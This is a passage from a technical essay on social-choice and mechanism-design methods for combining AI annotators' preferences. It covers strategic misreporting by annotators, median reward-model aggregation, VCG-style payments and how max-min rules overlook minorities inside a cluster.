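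The most useful lie depends on how the developer measures welfare. Under min-max regret, members of type B gain by exaggerating, and doubling the type's rewards raised what it receives to 1.50. Under max-min on raw rewards, with each type's least-liked response fixed at zero, they gain by making their choices less consistent. If they halve the apparent gaps between their rewards, they look worse off than they are and receive 1.48.

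Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best average reward in the worst case. They build on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either let one voter decide or restrict the outcome to two options.

As an alternative, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a reward model to each annotator and taking the median of each parameter. Under further assumptions, this leaves annotators little incentive to lie. But the median ignores any group that makes up less than half of the population. If type A cares only about one feature and type B only about another, their parameters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). When 80% of annotators are type A and 20% are type B, the median is (1, 0), the same as type A's parameters. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the resulting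 policy approaches the one with the best average reward as the number of annotators grows. Their proof assumes that the median approaches the average, which here is (0.8, 0.2), so the claim fails for a population with a distinct minority.

### Paying for influence

Park and colleagues use payments to discourage lying. Annotators in their scheme report a probability for every candidate answer, called a "probabilistic opinion", rather than picking one answer.

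A minimum rule takes the lowest probability that any annotator gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. This can give annotators a reason to lie. Suppose there are two answers, and all annotators but one give the first a probability of 0.2, while the last annotator gives it 0.6. The rule then gives the first answer 1/3. If the last annotator reports 0.87 instead, the rule gives it about 0.6, which is what that annotator wanted, no matter how many others disagree.

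To prevent this, let $p_i$ be annotator $i$'s true opinion, $P_i$ the reported one, and $d$ a measure of distance between opinions. The developer chooses the distribution $\hat p$ with the smallest total distance to the reports, and charges each annotator for the harm their report does to the others:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_p\sum_i d(P_i,p),\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,\hat p)-\min_p\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p).$$

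The annotator wants to minimize the distance from $\hat p$ to their true opinion plus the payment, which is

$$d(p_i,\hat p)+\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,\hat p)-\min_p\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what annotator $i$ reports. The first two terms together are the total that the developer would minimize if $P_i$ equalled $p_i$. So if the annotator reports truthfully, the developer minimizes exactly what the annotator wants minimized, whatever the others report. This adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory.

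For example, suppose nine annotators give the first answer a probability of 0.2 and one gives it 0.6. If $d$ is the KL divergence from the result to the opinion, the best $\hat p$ is the plain average, 0.24. By reporting 1 instead of 0.6, the dissenter could move $\hat p$ to 0.28, which would reduce the dissenter's distance by 0.07 but raise the payment by 0.11.

The mechanism maximizes the sum of annotators' welfare, where each person's welfare is minus their distance from the result. Other distances lead to other ways of averaging the reports, controlled by a parameter $\alpha$. The plain average has $\alpha=1$, and the minimum rule is the limit as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$. (Park and colleagues pair the KL divergence with the geometric mean, $\alpha=0$, but that requires swapping the divergence's two arguments.)

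The theorem does not cover the max-min objective, because it applies only to finite $\alpha$ and its welfare function is always a sum. A more negative $\alpha$ changes the loss the mechanism assumes each annotator feels, but does not give the worst-off person more priority. For an annotator with an opinion of 0.2 and an outcome of 1/3, the assumed loss is 0.04 with $\alpha=1$ and about 430 with $\alpha=-20$. If annotators' real losses differ from the assumed ones, truth-telling may no longer be their best strategy. The payment also works only because it makes each annotator's own loss equal the developer's total, up to a constant, whereas the max-min objective uses a minimum instead of a total.

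Ordinary paid annotators would break several other assumptions. Annotators must care about the trained model exactly as much as the payment rule is designed for. Someone who cares only about money does best by reporting the consensus, which costs nothing. In the example, a dissenter who cares half as much as assumed would report 0.41 instead of 0.6. Annotators must also act independently and all judge the same questions, but many datasets have only one choice per comparison.

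The payments also fall mainly on annotators with minority views. The honest dissenter pays 0.041, about 85 times the 0.0005 that each of the other nine pays. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect such charges as taxes, or that AI companies could use negative payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. If a company deducted the payments from wages, annotators with unusual views would earn the least and have the most reason to leave.

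### Disagreement within a cluster

Even if all annotators are careful and honest, the max-min rule protects only the average member of each cluster, because each cluster's reward model is fit to its members' pooled comparisons.

Suppose a quarter of type B really dislikes the compromise as much as response 1, and EM leaves them in the same cluster as the rest. The cluster's pooled rewards for the three responses are then about 0, 1.92 and 1.09. The max-min policy gives type A and this cluster an apparent reward of 1.10 each, but the larger part of the cluster actually receives 1.29 and the smaller part 0.70, only slightly more than the 0.67 it gets from the untrained model. The smaller part is the true worst-off group, but the objective doesn't include it as a separate type.

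The developer could look for annotators whose held-out choices the cluster's reward model predicts badly, and fit another type to them. The people who dislike the compromise would receive 0.94 if they had their own reward model. However, their choices are identical to those of the pretenders described earlier, so a developer who sees only comparisons cannot include one group and exclude the other.
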